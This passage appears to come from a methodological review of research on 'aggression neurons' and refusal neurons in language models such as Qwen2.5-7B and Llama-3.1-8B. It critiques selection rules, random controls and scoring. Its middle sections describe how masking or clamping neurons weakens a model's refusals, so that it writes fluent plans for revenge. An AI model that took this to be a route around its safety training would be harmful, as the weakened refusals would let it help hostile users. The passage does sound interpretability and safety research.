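This calculation probably exaggerates the role of luck. Many edits to the same model share most of their neurons, so they are not 80 independent attempts, and a model may refuse some questions so firmly that small changes never affect them. A standard correction for multiple tests is cautious for the same reason. It divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 80, giving a p-value threshold of about 0.0006 that only Qwen's result meets.

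Averages are less vulnerable to this problem. Across both methods and all percentages, edits to Qwen's middle layers averaged 21%, or about 16 questions, compared with two in the unedited model. The middle is still the best of four layer ranges, but luck in picking one range can't explain so large an increase. The unedited Llama scored 8%. Its average was also 8% when Lee and colleagues edited its bottom layers, the range they single out as its weak point, and 7% when they edited all layers, so on average neither set of edits raised its aggression.

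These averages combine masking with forced activation, so if one method made Llama more aggressive and the other made it less so, the two effects would partly cancel out. A separate average for each method would be more informative, as would choosing the best setting on half of the questions and measuring its effect on the other half.

### Larger edits did not give steadily larger effects

For most models, Lee and colleagues found that aggression peaked with somewhere between 1% and 10% of neurons edited, then levelled off or fell. If each selected neuron added a little to a model's aggression, the effect should have grown steadily as more were edited. In Llama's bottom layers, aggression rose, fell, rose again and fell again. The test had 75 questions, so some of these swings may reflect changes in only a few answers.

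The effect of editing different layers didn't follow a simple pattern either. Qwen and Mistral responded most to edits in the middle layers, while Phi barely responded to edits in any layer. In Qwen, editing the middle layers had a larger effect than editing all of them, which is odd if aggression depends on how many aggression neurons an edit reaches.

Lee and colleagues write that, for Llama, aggression was relatively high only in the bottom layers, with a maximum of 17%, but they also give 19% as Llama's overall maximum. Either another layer range reached 19%, in which case the bottom layers weren't the most sensitive, or one of the figures is wrong.

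Lee and colleagues identified each model's key layers as the range that gave the largest increase. The increases for Llama and Mistral were small, so the researchers might have identified a different range with another set of questions. Still, different models could well process aggression in different layers, since their developers trained them on different data and in different ways.

Part of the irregularity comes from the scoring. Under forced activation of 10% of its neurons, Qwen answered one of the revenge questions with a short introduction followed by an endless run of colons and line-break codes. Under the judge's instructions, an answer like this counts as safe. Lee and colleagues point out that aggression appears to fall at this setting because the text breaks down, not because the model is safer.

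Every fall in the curves is hard to interpret because the percentage doesn't separate refusals from nonsense. Suppose an edit leaves 40 of the 75 answers readable, and 27 of those are aggressive. The score is 36% of all 75 answers, the same as Qwen's maximum, although about two thirds of the readable answers are aggressive. If a slightly larger edit leaves only 15 answers readable and all of them are aggressive, the score falls to 20%. Labelling each answer as a refusal, readable and aggressive, readable and harmless, or broken would have avoided this.

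Holding units at a fixed value can be very destructive even when the value is realistic. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 90 units, among the attention and feed-forward units of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that are strongly active on every kind of task. Setting these 90 to zero reduced the model's scores on four benchmarks to zero. Holding each one at its own average during an answer did the same, because the model depended on how the values changed from token to token.

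AAPE is unlikely to select neurons that are active on every input, but forced activation removes the same kind of information from every neuron it is applied to.

### Why switching the neurons off raised aggression

Qwen's score rose to 36% when Lee and colleagues masked neurons in its middle layers. Forced activation also raised the score, to a peak above 29%. At most one of these results fits the idea that aggression rises and falls with the neurons' activity.

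The experiment also had very little chance of finding the expected decrease, although it could detect an increase. The unedited Qwen gave two aggressive answers, so an edit could remove at most two. Testing whether the neurons are necessary for aggression would require a baseline where aggressive answers are common, such as a model without safety training or prompts that already get past Qwen's refusals.

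A related study by the same group has the same problem. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, used a very similar entropy score to find neurons for six emotions, then masked them while the model named the emotion in a dialogue. Masking the disgust neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its accuracy on disgust from 96% to 37%, but masking the 1,882 anger neurons slightly raised its accuracy on anger.

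They suggest that other neurons compensated for the missing ones. That is possible, but compensation would explain an unchanged score better than a higher one. It also makes the claim hard to test, because a fall in accuracy then counts as evidence that the neurons matter and a rise as evidence that they have substitutes. Whether or not other neurons compensated, a low entropy score doesn't reliably predict the effect of masking.

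There are three plausible explanations for Qwen's result. The selected neurons may support refusal, they may include neurons that prefer non-aggressive text, or the edit may simply damage the model. Each predicts something different:

| Experiment | The neurons support refusal | Some neurons prefer non-aggressive text | The edit causes general damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask only neurons that prefer aggressive text | Aggression still rises | Aggression stays the same or falls | Aggression rises if the edit is large enough |
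| Mask random neurons, with the same number in each layer | Little change | Little change | A similar rise |
| Politely ask for harmful help that isn't aggressive, such as forging an invoice | The model complies more often | Little change | The model complies more often, but with poorer answers |
| Ask ordinary questions | Normal answers | Colder or more hostile answers | Poorer answers |

Lee and colleagues ran none of these experiments. Their paper, including its appendices, contains no test with randomly chosen neurons, and they used only the 75 questions about aggression. Other studies do provide some evidence for choosing between the explanations.

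#### Damage to refusal

If the selected set includes neurons that help a model recognise a threat and refuse, masking them should turn refusals into answers without making the text worse. The examples from Qwen seem to fit this prediction, since with masking at both 5% and 10% the model wrote fluent, orderly plans that included advice to consider the law and ethics. That advice is easier to explain by a weaker tendency to refuse than by a stronger tendency towards violence.

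The location also fits the explanation. *Tripwire* (2026) identifies 2,500 neurons related to safety in each of three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, most are in layers 15 to 21 of 28, and almost none are in the early layers. This range overlaps the middle of the model, where Lee and colleagues found the largest effect. Llama-3.1 is a worse fit because its safety neurons are most common in layers 12 to 16, but Lee and colleagues found more aggression after editing the bottom layers. Since the average edit to those bottom layers had no effect, this mismatch isn't strong evidence against the explanation.

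Qwen may also be more sensitive to this kind of edit than the other models. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) measured the difference between how strongly a model favours words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". In Qwen models, feed-forward neurons were responsible for much of this difference, and removing the most important ones reduced it by as much as 61%. In Llama, the signal was spread out and mostly bypassed the feed-forward blocks. This would help explain why Qwen changed so much more than Llama, although Liu and colleagues studied different versions of Qwen.

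Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the refusal explanation. When they removed about 50 neurons that control how a refusal is worded, the format of the reply changed on 80% of 520 harmful requests, but the model gave harmful help on only three, each time with a disclaimer. Removing the usual wording of a refusal was therefore not enough to make the model comply. Lee and colleagues edited hundreds of times as many neurons, so they may also have changed neurons involved in the decision to refuse, but nobody has checked whether the two sets overlap.

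An edit can weaken refusal without targeting it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal states to encourage some behaviour. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its rate of harmful compliance from 4% to 42%. Across six models, the change in compliance was correlated with the steering vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction. So an edit unrelated to aggression can produce an increase as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

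The main difficulty for this explanation is the result of forced activation. If the neurons support refusal, holding them at the values they have on aggressive text should make the model refuse more, but Qwen became more aggressive. Refusal may depend on the neurons responding to the request at the right moment, which they can't do when held at a constant value, whether that value is zero or not. That would fit the results of Ji and colleagues, but it is a guess.

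#### Neurons that prefer non-aggressive text

AAPE does not account for which corpus a neuron is more active on, so the selected set may contain many neurons that are more active on friendly text. Masking those neurons could make the model more hostile.

This explanation is also consistent with forced activation, which sets each neuron to its average value on aggressive text. That value is low for neurons that are more active on friendly text, so both methods effectively switch them off. Forced activation also sets the neurons that are more active on aggressive text to their average on such text, so it should raise aggression at least as much as masking does, as long as the output stays readable. Qwen's peak aggression was lower with forced activation, but broken text may have lowered it.

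A mixed set of neurons could also produce uneven curves. Liu and colleagues found that removing 50 neurons had a smaller effect than removing 10 when they ignored whether each neuron promoted or suppressed refusal. The larger group contained more neurons whose opposite effects partly cancelled out. The balance between neurons that respond more to aggressive text and those that respond more to non-aggressive text may have shifted in the same way as Lee and colleagues moved from 1% to 10%.

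The closest thing to a direct test comes from Basu and colleagues, who used some of the same models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and selected only neurons that fired more often on aggressive text. They write that damping these neurons on its own tended to make the text degenerate or evasive, and they don't mention it becoming more aggressive. This is a little evidence that the direction of preference matters, but they give no figures for damping on its own, they built their corpora differently, and damping is a gentler edit than masking.

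The style of Qwen's answers is some evidence against the explanation that the model lost neurons for warmth and gratitude. That loss might be expected to make a model curt or unpleasant, but the printed answers are polite and thorough. It also isn't obvious why it would make a model willing to plan someone's punishment. One possible reason is that some of the neurons that prefer non-aggressive text may also fire when the model politely declines a request. In that case, this explanation and the one about refusal would both be true.

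#### General damage

Changing thousands of neurons can harm a model whatever those neurons do. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that masking the most active 1% of neurons lowered performance on medical tasks by 20%, and masking 5% lowered it by 62.6%. AAPE does not specifically select the most active neurons, so masking 5% of the neurons it selects should do less harm.

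Refusal, which developers add late in training, may be one of the first behaviours to fail when a model is disturbed. Several studies have found that crude disturbances weaken it while the model can still write. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added random noise to the activations in every layer. Harmful answers became more common in most of the models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by up to 27%. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering models in a random direction can raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The increases of 4 to 11 points that Lee and colleagues found in Llama, Mistral and Phi are within that range.

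Unlike the other models in Shahani and Scheutz's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no text as noise increased, and gave no readable harmful answers at any level they tried. Lee and colleagues did get readable harmful answers from this model, so their masking wasn't equivalent to adding noise everywhere. The fluent text at 10% masking is also evidence against the explanation that masking works by damaging the model generally. But masking certain layers differs from adding noise to all of them, and only a test that masks random neurons could rule this explanation out.

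Shahani and Scheutz also found that Mistral 7B Instruct gave harmful answers to 70% of their harmful instructions before they added any noise. Lee and colleagues measured 5% for the unedited Mistral on their questions. The two groups used different questions and judges, and may have used different versions of the model. But the gap suggests that a low score on the 75 questions doesn't mean a model reliably refuses other harmful requests, and that another set of questions could have given quite different increases.

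For Qwen, damage to refusal is the most likely of the three explanations. It accounts for the fluent plans, the ethical disclaimers and the location in the middle layers, and neurons that respond more strongly to non-aggressive text may well be part of the mechanism. For the other three models, the increases are small enough that general damage, together with choosing the highest score, could explain them all.

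### The authors' limitations and the strongest fair reading

Lee and colleagues list two limitations. They worked mainly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. They also didn't study how aggression neurons form during training, which would matter to anyone hoping to prevent them. Elsewhere they acknowledge that neurons can be chosen and edited in endless ways, that their results only illustrate some typical patterns, and that general rules would need more validation.

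Both limitations rest on the assumption that the neurons they found are aggression neurons. Lee and colleagues don't discuss whether editing other neurons would have given the same result, or whether the edits weakened refusal without adding any aggression. But they note that the edited models seem less bound by ethical restrictions, and they present the study as being about ways around safety training. Their description of the results is therefore compatible with the refusal explanation, even though their title is about aggression.

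The Qwen result is strong evidence of a security weakness. Someone with access to the model's internals can make it answer many hostile requests that it normally refuses, without retraining it or rewording the requests. The increase is too large to be explained by picking the best setting, and it appeared with two editing methods. Input and output filters, or further training to refuse, would not necessarily protect an open model against someone who can change its activations directly.

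The case for "aggression neurons" as a cause of aggression is much weaker. It rests mainly on forced activation, which raised Qwen's score, as one would expect from the name. But masking the same neurons raised the score by the same amount or slightly more, so the effect can't be due simply to the neurons being on. Lee and colleagues found a set of feed-forward neurons in Qwen whose normal, changing activity helps to keep the model from answering hostile requests, unless random neurons in the same layers do the same.

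## Comparing selected neurons with random ones

Without a comparison with random neurons, the experiments of Lee and colleagues can't show that AAPE found anything special. The most detailed such comparison concerns refusal rather than aggression. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing which parts of a model to remove, including choosing at random.

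Each of their units is one row of a weight matrix, not a neuron in the usual sense. A row holds the weights that produce a single number in the matrix's output, and the matrices include those in the attention layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows. About two thirds of them compute one of the two factors in a gated feed-forward neuron. Zeroing one of these rows makes its factor zero, which masks the neuron. Zeroing any other row instead removes one entry of an attention vector or of a whole block's output.

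### Removing what a rule calls unimportant

A good ranking should be right at both ends. Eswar and colleagues zeroed the rows that each rule ranked lowest and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, then did the same with the rows it ranked highest. If the ranking is correct, the first edit does little harm and the second ruins the model. They tested five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 before editing:

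| Rule | What it scores a row by | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random number | 762,000 | 645,000 |
| Magnitude | Average size of its weights | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | Size of its weights and of their usual inputs | 360,000 | 976,000 |
| Mean activation | Average size of its output | 140,000 | 931,000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Its share of the credit for the prediction | 830 | 8,320,000 |
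| Integrated gradients | The effect of turning it up from zero | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | Its average rank under the two attribution methods | 66 | 1,540,000 |

Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the 30% of rows ranked lowest by mean activation therefore leaves a model that predicts no better than random guessing. Differences between the larger numbers in the table mean very little, because the models that produced them no longer work as language models.

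Both attribution methods targeted the next-token prediction. Integrated gradients raised activations gradually from zero in 16 steps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It divides the output score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs in the same way, and so on back through the layers. If two units contributed 8 and 2 to a score of 10, they get 80% and 20% of the credit.

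At 30%, even integrated gradients reduced average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 67% to 38%, not far above the roughly 30% that collapsed models score. The rules are easier to compare at 10%, where perplexity was 18 for integrated gradients, 219 for LRP and about 8,700 for mean activation.

Mean activation was sometimes the better choice. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10% of rows it ranked lowest left perplexity unchanged at 19, while choosing the rows by integrated gradients raised it to 57. But with 20% removed, the model edited by mean activation had collapsed. A rule that works for one model and one size of edit may fail for another.

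### A ranking can be stable and still be wrong

Researchers often check a selection rule by rerunning it on more data to see whether the ranking changes. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings from 8 text samples with rankings from 128. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.994 for mean activation, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for LRP, yet both methods were far better than mean activation at finding rows the model could do without.

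Stability shows only that a rule has enough data to give a consistent result. Ranking rows by their position in the model's file would be perfectly stable but useless. Lee and colleagues used a million texts in each corpus, so their list of neurons would probably change very little with another million texts of the same kind, but this would not be evidence that the neurons affect aggression.

The same experiments show why the choice of random baseline matters. Eswar and colleagues built random sets with the same number of rows in each layer as the 30% that LRP ranked lowest. Zeroing these sets in Llama-3.1-8B gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 for LRP's own choice. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 649 and 724. Within each layer, LRP was therefore no better than chance at finding dispensable rows, and its whole advantage over ordinary random selection came from how many rows it took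 from each layer. Integrated gradients did beat its layer-matched control, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301. But ordinary random selection gave 762,000, so most of the advantage of integrated gradients over it also came from how many rows were taken from each layer.

Comparing selected neurons with random neurons from the whole model would therefore make any rule that happens to pick the right layers look better than it is. A layer-matched random control removes this advantage. It should also use many random sets, because their effects vary widely. When the researchers zeroed a random 5% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B, the average perplexity over three random draws was 5,647 in one case and 101 in another. A few rows probably cause most of the damage, and a random set may or may not include them.

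### Choosing rows for their effect on refusal

A rule that is good at finding the rows that support a general ability, such as predicting Wikipedia text, could still be bad at finding the rows for a particular behaviour. Eswar and colleagues therefore adapted the test to refusal in four instruction-tuned models, using harmful requests in five categories: hate, crime, adult content, medical and legal. The medical and legal categories probably cover requests for unqualified professional advice, which Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), from the same lab, list among the things a model should refuse.

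To select rows, they used 64 pairs of matching harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt, they measured how strongly the model preferred words that open a refusal over words that open a compliant answer, much as Liu and colleagues did. They then used attribution to calculate each row's contribution to this preference. Rows scored highly if they pushed the model towards compliance more on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones, with a penalty subtracted for any row that mattered for ordinary text. Zeroing the rows with the highest scores should make a model refuse more.

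Before editing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 48.8% of 500 new hate prompts. Zeroing rows chosen by attribution raised its refusal of hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95% and increased perplexity by only two to four points. Zeroing rows chosen by mean activation lowered refusal of hate prompts to 12.4%, and zeroing random rows lowered it to 38.4%. These are the highest refusal rates each selection rule reached in settings that kept perplexity and refusals of harmless prompts within limits.

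Eswar and colleagues' explanation is that mean activation selects the most active rows, whatever they do. Some of these rows help produce refusals, so zeroing them makes the model more compliant. At most 0.01% of mean activation's top-ranked rows had a strong preference for compliance or refusal on harmful prompts, compared with 1.9% to 8.5% for the attribution methods.

This makes it less surprising that masking "aggression neurons" made Qwen2.5-7B more aggressive, since switching off units chosen by their activity can move a behaviour in the wrong direction. But the Qwen neurons were selected with AAPE, which tends to favour units that rarely fire, whereas Eswar and colleagues used mean activation, which favours the most active ones. They didn't test AAPE, so their result doesn't establish the cause of the reversal in Qwen.

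Editing random rows had much less effect in Qwen3-8B than in Llama, changing refusal rates by about three percentage points or less in every category. This is slight evidence that general damage did not cause the increase in Qwen2.5-7B, although the models and edits differed. *The Rogue Scalpel* found that untargeted changes can also make models comply with more harmful requests.

The selected rows only modestly support the idea that refusal depends mainly on feed-forward neurons. Eswar and colleagues call refusal concentrated in the feed-forward blocks because, in Llama-3.1-8B, 77.6% of the top 1% of rows ranked by LRP compute factors of gated neurons. But such rows make up 66.7% of all rows in the model, so a random selection would have looked nearly as concentrated. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures are 69.4% and 63.2%.

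Which attribution method worked better also depended on the model. Integrated gradients gave more refusal than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but each method gave more refusal in five of the ten comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues applied one rule to four models from different developers, so even if AAPE found the right neurons in one model, it might have missed them in the others.

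### Random rows from the same layers

The most important control uses random rows with the same number in each layer as the selected set. Eswar and colleagues ran it for LRP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three random sets for each category:

| Category | Rows zeroed | Refusal with selected rows | Refusal with random rows (average) | Highest of the three random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 38.6% |
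| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 36.0% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The selected rows did much better than the random sets in every category. The comparison favours the selected rows, because the researchers chose the best of 36 settings for them and tried the random sets only at that setting. But this can't explain the gap on hate prompts, where refusal with the selected rows ranged from 61% to 81% across the six reported settings, well above the rate for the highest random set.

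On hate prompts, removing the random rows lowered refusal from about 49% to 27%, while removing the selected rows raised it to 81%. The selected edit therefore raised refusal by about 33 percentage points over the unedited model, and the rest of its 54-point lead over the control came from the drop caused by the random edit. That drop also shows that removing arbitrary rows from the right layers is enough to weaken refusal considerably, as the "general damage" explanation of the aggression results would predict.

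The medical result may be the weakest in the table, although it looks like the strongest. To get the model to refuse these requests, the researchers had to zero 10% of all rows. Zeroing a random 10% in the base version of the model, without matching the layers, raised perplexity above 20,000. They don't report perplexity for the layer-matched controls, but a model that produces nonsense would also score close to zero, because nonsense isn't a refusal. The penalty also steered the selection away from rows that are important for ordinary text, while the random rows were chosen without it. The control therefore shows that the choice of rows within a layer matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of finding rows related to refusal from the effect of avoiding rows that keep the model working.

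*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter control than matching on layer alone. It draws random neurons that match the selected ones on both layer and overall size of contribution, so that the control neurons aren't just weaker. It also replaces each activation with its average on harmless prompts, which is gentler than setting it to zero. But it draws only one random set, and random sets can differ a lot. For aggression neurons, a good control would match on layer, firing rate and size of contribution, and repeat the draw many times.

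### What the refusal edits cost

Specificity also requires an edit to leave other behaviour unchanged, and these edits didn't. After the edits for hate and crime, the model refused at most 8% of harmless prompts on similar topics to the harmful ones. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts written to look harmful, refusals rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88% across the attribution edits.

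The edits also made the model worse at arithmetic. The unedited model solved 51% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but after the edits for hate and crime it solved between 17% and 29%. The LRP edits for medical and legal requests reduced the GSM8K score to zero and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 45 percentage points.

The refusal scores may also partly reflect wording rather than actual refusal. The selection method identifies rows that affect the opening words of a refusal, and the classifier that scores the answers is sensitive to those same words. A model that opened with "Unfortunately" and then answered the question might count as refusing. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that the edits also worked on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests, where refusal of hate and crime questions reached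 76% to 98%.

The SorryBench results offer limited reassurance. The classifier used for the original prompts also scored these results, so the new questions don't test whether it mistakes the wording of a refusal for a real one. After the random edit for crime, the model refused 84% of SorryBench's crime questions, within the 76% to 86% range for the three attribution rules. The layer-matched controls have no published SorryBench scores, so the evidence for a clear advantage of the selected rows comes from the original prompts.

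### How different two working sets can be

LRP and integrated gradients both produced refusal, but they selected mostly different rows. Eswar and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of rows two sets share by the number that appear in at least one. For the top 1% of rows under each method, the index was between 3% and 6% in every model and category.

They read this as meaning that only three to six of every 100 top-ranked rows are common to both sets, but that is too low. Suppose that each method selects 100 rows and 11 of them are the same. The two sets then contain 189 different rows between them, and 11 divided by 189 is 5.8%. For two sets of equal size with a Jaccard index of J:

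share of each set in common = 2J ÷ (1 + J)

An index of 3% to 6% therefore means that about 6% to 11% of each set also appears in the other. Two random sets of this size would share only 1% of their rows, so the methods agree far more than expected by chance. Still, around 90% of each set does not appear in the other.

The size of the sets matters when reading such figures. Two random selections of 10% of a model's neurons have an average Jaccard index of about 5.3%. Basu and colleagues use the same index to compare aggression neurons across languages. An index of 5% there would be close to chance for sets of 10%, but about ten times the chance level for sets of 1%.

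Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant. That is probably right, but the evidence has two gaps. The overlap figures describe the top 1% of rows, whereas the edits for hate prompts in Llama-3.1-8B zeroed 2% under LRP and 0.5% under integrated gradients. Also, nobody removed only the rows that both methods selected. The two methods share about 1,500 rows in that model's top 1% for hate, and these might be responsible for much of the effect. Zeroing only the rows unique to each method would settle the question.

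Separate sets of rows could still belong to the same mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, LRP selects rows mostly from the middle and late layers, while integrated gradients selects more from the early ones. The two edits could interrupt the same process at different points.

The overlap between categories is more informative about what the rows do. In Qwen3-8B, the rows LRP selects for hate and crime have a Jaccard index of 44.5%, so about 62% of each set appears in the other. For medical and legal requests, the share is about 45%. Between either of the first two categories and either of the last two, it is at most 23%. Rows that affect refusal of threats may therefore have little to do with refusal of other harmful requests, which is a reason not to treat "aggression" and "harmfulness" as the same when selecting neurons.

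Eswar and colleagues showed that removing certain rows is enough to make a model refuse more, but they say explicitly that they didn't test whether refusal depends on any particular set of rows. If many different sets can produce refusal, no single set is likely to be where refusal happens. The same caution applies to any set of aggression neurons.

### What "statistically certified" safety neurons are

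*Tripwire*, which found safety neurons mainly in the middle and later layers of three models, describes them as "statistically certified". The certificate covers much less than the name suggests. The method records activations at the last token of 200 harmful and 200 ordinary prompts. It treats the two factors of each gated neuron as separate units, so Qwen2.5-7B has 1,060,864 candidates. A unit passes if it satisfies three conditions:

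- **Direction.** Its average activation is higher on harmful prompts.
- **Significance.** A Welch t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with their expected random variation, finds a difference. A correction for the number of tests keeps the expected share of false positives at or below 5%.
- **Specificity.** Its average on exam questions is no more than halfway from its average on ordinary prompts to its average on harmful ones.

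A false positive is a unit whose average activation doesn't really differ between harmful and ordinary prompts. The 5% limit on false positives doesn't show how many of the selected units help the model refuse. As with the corpora for AAPE, the two sets of prompts differ in topic and style, so a unit that responds to chemistry could meet all three conditions.

The significance test is also easy to pass. *Tripwire* notes that activations differ between the two kinds of prompt in almost every neuron. With 200 prompts of each kind and nearly every unit passing, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough. If activations follow a bell curve, a unit with that difference would have a higher value on a random harmful prompt than on a random ordinary one only 56% of the time. Most of the selection happens afterwards, when the method ranks the remaining units by AUROC and keeps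 the top 1,000 or 2,500.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why correcting for multiple tests isn't enough. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Because they ran many tests without correcting for them, they found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces the mistake with a version of the language model BERT that has random weights. Some of its activation patterns still correlate with whether a film review is positive.

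A correction removes those weak correlations, but not the more serious error of assuming that the model uses whatever information about harmfulness a neuron contains. Running *Tripwire*'s selection on a model with random weights would be a useful extra control. Many units would probably pass there too, because harmful and ordinary prompts contain different words, even though such a model has never learned to refuse anything.

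The better evidence for *Tripwire*'s neurons comes from changing them. The method holds each selected unit at its average value on harmful prompts, which is a form of forced activation. When 2,500 units were held this way at all times, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) fell from 33.1% to 0.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 24.1% to 1.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. But Llama also refused 31.3% of ordinary questions, and the quality score of its answers fell from 6.60 to 4.85 out of 10. The much smaller losses that *Tripwire* emphasises come from a version that uses a detector to edit the model only when a request looks harmful.

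*Tripwire* compares its units with those chosen by a probe trained to recognise harmful prompts. In Llama, the probe selected 10,811 units, and holding them reduced successful attacks to 0.1% but made the model refuse half of ordinary questions. *Tripwire* therefore achieved a similar effect with fewer units and less damage. But it includes no comparison with random units. Some of the fall in successful attacks could come from damage to the model, since an incoherent answer isn't a successful attack. The rise in refusals of ordinary questions suggests that the edit also triggers refusal.

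When Lee and colleagues applied forced activation to Qwen2.5-7B, it had the opposite effect. Different selection rules may explain this, since *Tripwire* kept only units that are more active on harmful prompts and measured them at the end of the user's request, while AAPE did neither. In *Tripwire*, holding units at a constant value made the same model refuse more, which weakens one possible explanation of the aggression results, that holding refusal neurons constant stops them from working.

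## Why a successful edit does not show where a behaviour is produced

Suppose that Lee and colleagues had run the missing control, and that editing random neurons in the same layers of Qwen had changed nothing. General damage would then be an unlikely explanation for the change in behaviour, but the result still wouldn't show that the selected neurons produce aggression. Editing neurons that seem related to a behaviour can change it even if it is produced elsewhere.

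### A network with a spare neuron

Take a network with one input, u, which is 1 for a hostile prompt and 0 for a calm one. Neuron A copies the input. Neuron B sits in a later layer and fires only if A has failed to pass the signal on. The output, y, is the hostility of the reply:

a = u

b = max(0, u − a)

y = a + b

| Prompt | Edit | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
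| Hostile | Mask A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hostile | Mask B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hostile | Mask both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm | Hold A at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Calm | Hold B at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the unedited network, neuron A produces all the hostility and neuron B never fires. But A looks irrelevant because masking it changes nothing, and B looks like the source because holding it at 1 makes a calm reply hostile. Comparing B with randomly chosen neurons wouldn't catch the second mistake. If the network had a thousand more neurons with no connection to the output, holding B at 1 would increase hostility more than doing the same to any of them.

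If we add a neuron C that subtracts 1 from the output whenever the prompt is hostile, as a refusal neuron might, the output on hostile prompts falls to 0. Masking C brings it back to 1, although C never adds any hostility.

### What happened to knowledge neurons

Researchers have examined this inference most closely for factual knowledge. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched BERT, a small model that fills in missing words, for the neurons responsible for facts such as the capital of Ireland. They scored neurons by integrated gradients and kept those that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864.

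Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same edits to the most active neurons changed the probability by less than 2%. The 29% fall partly reflects how the neurons were chosen, because integrated gradients selects neurons by the estimated effect of masking them. A fall of that size would also lower a probability of 0.60 only to about 0.43, so the correct answer may still be the model's top answer.

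Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether knowing where a fact is helps to change it. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing adds noise to the words for the subject, such as "Paris", until the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the answer comes back, those layers carry the fact. Hase and colleagues then used the editing method ROME to write a false fact into one feed-forward block at a time.

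Edits generally worked no better where tracing found the fact, as they should have if a successful edit showed where the fact was stored. The correlation between edit success and the tracing result was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including one that erased a fact instead of replacing it, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

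These correlations are low partly because ROME's success varied little between layers. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. This is an even bigger problem for inferring where a fact is stored from a successful edit, because equally successful edits at layers 5 and 21 would locate the same fact in both layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They think that where a model carries a fact is a different question from where someone can best change it, not that causal tracing is wrong.

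Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing and editing in models that fill in masked words over several passes and in ordinary models of the same size, which write from left to right. In both kinds, tracing and editing pointed to the same broad region, the early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the last word of the subject. But the layers where editing worked best didn't exactly match the traced layers, so Park and Jo chose their editing layers by testing them. Tracing may therefore be a reasonable guide to the region that works on average, even if it can't identify the best layer for a particular fact.

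Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned what the edits change. Using the method of Dai and colleagues, they "located" grammatical number in two neurons of BERT, one for "this" and "that" and one for "these" and "those". Masking the plural neuron made plural words less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, though that word only often comes before plural nouns and doesn't require one. The neuron seems to follow which words tend to appear together rather than the grammatical rule itself. Masking these neurons changed the model's choice between the correct and incorrect form in at most 5.2% of cases.

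ROME changed answers far more reliably, but the changes were narrow. After an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". An edit to aggression neurons could be just as narrow, so it needs testing on reworded requests.

### Random locations can work as well

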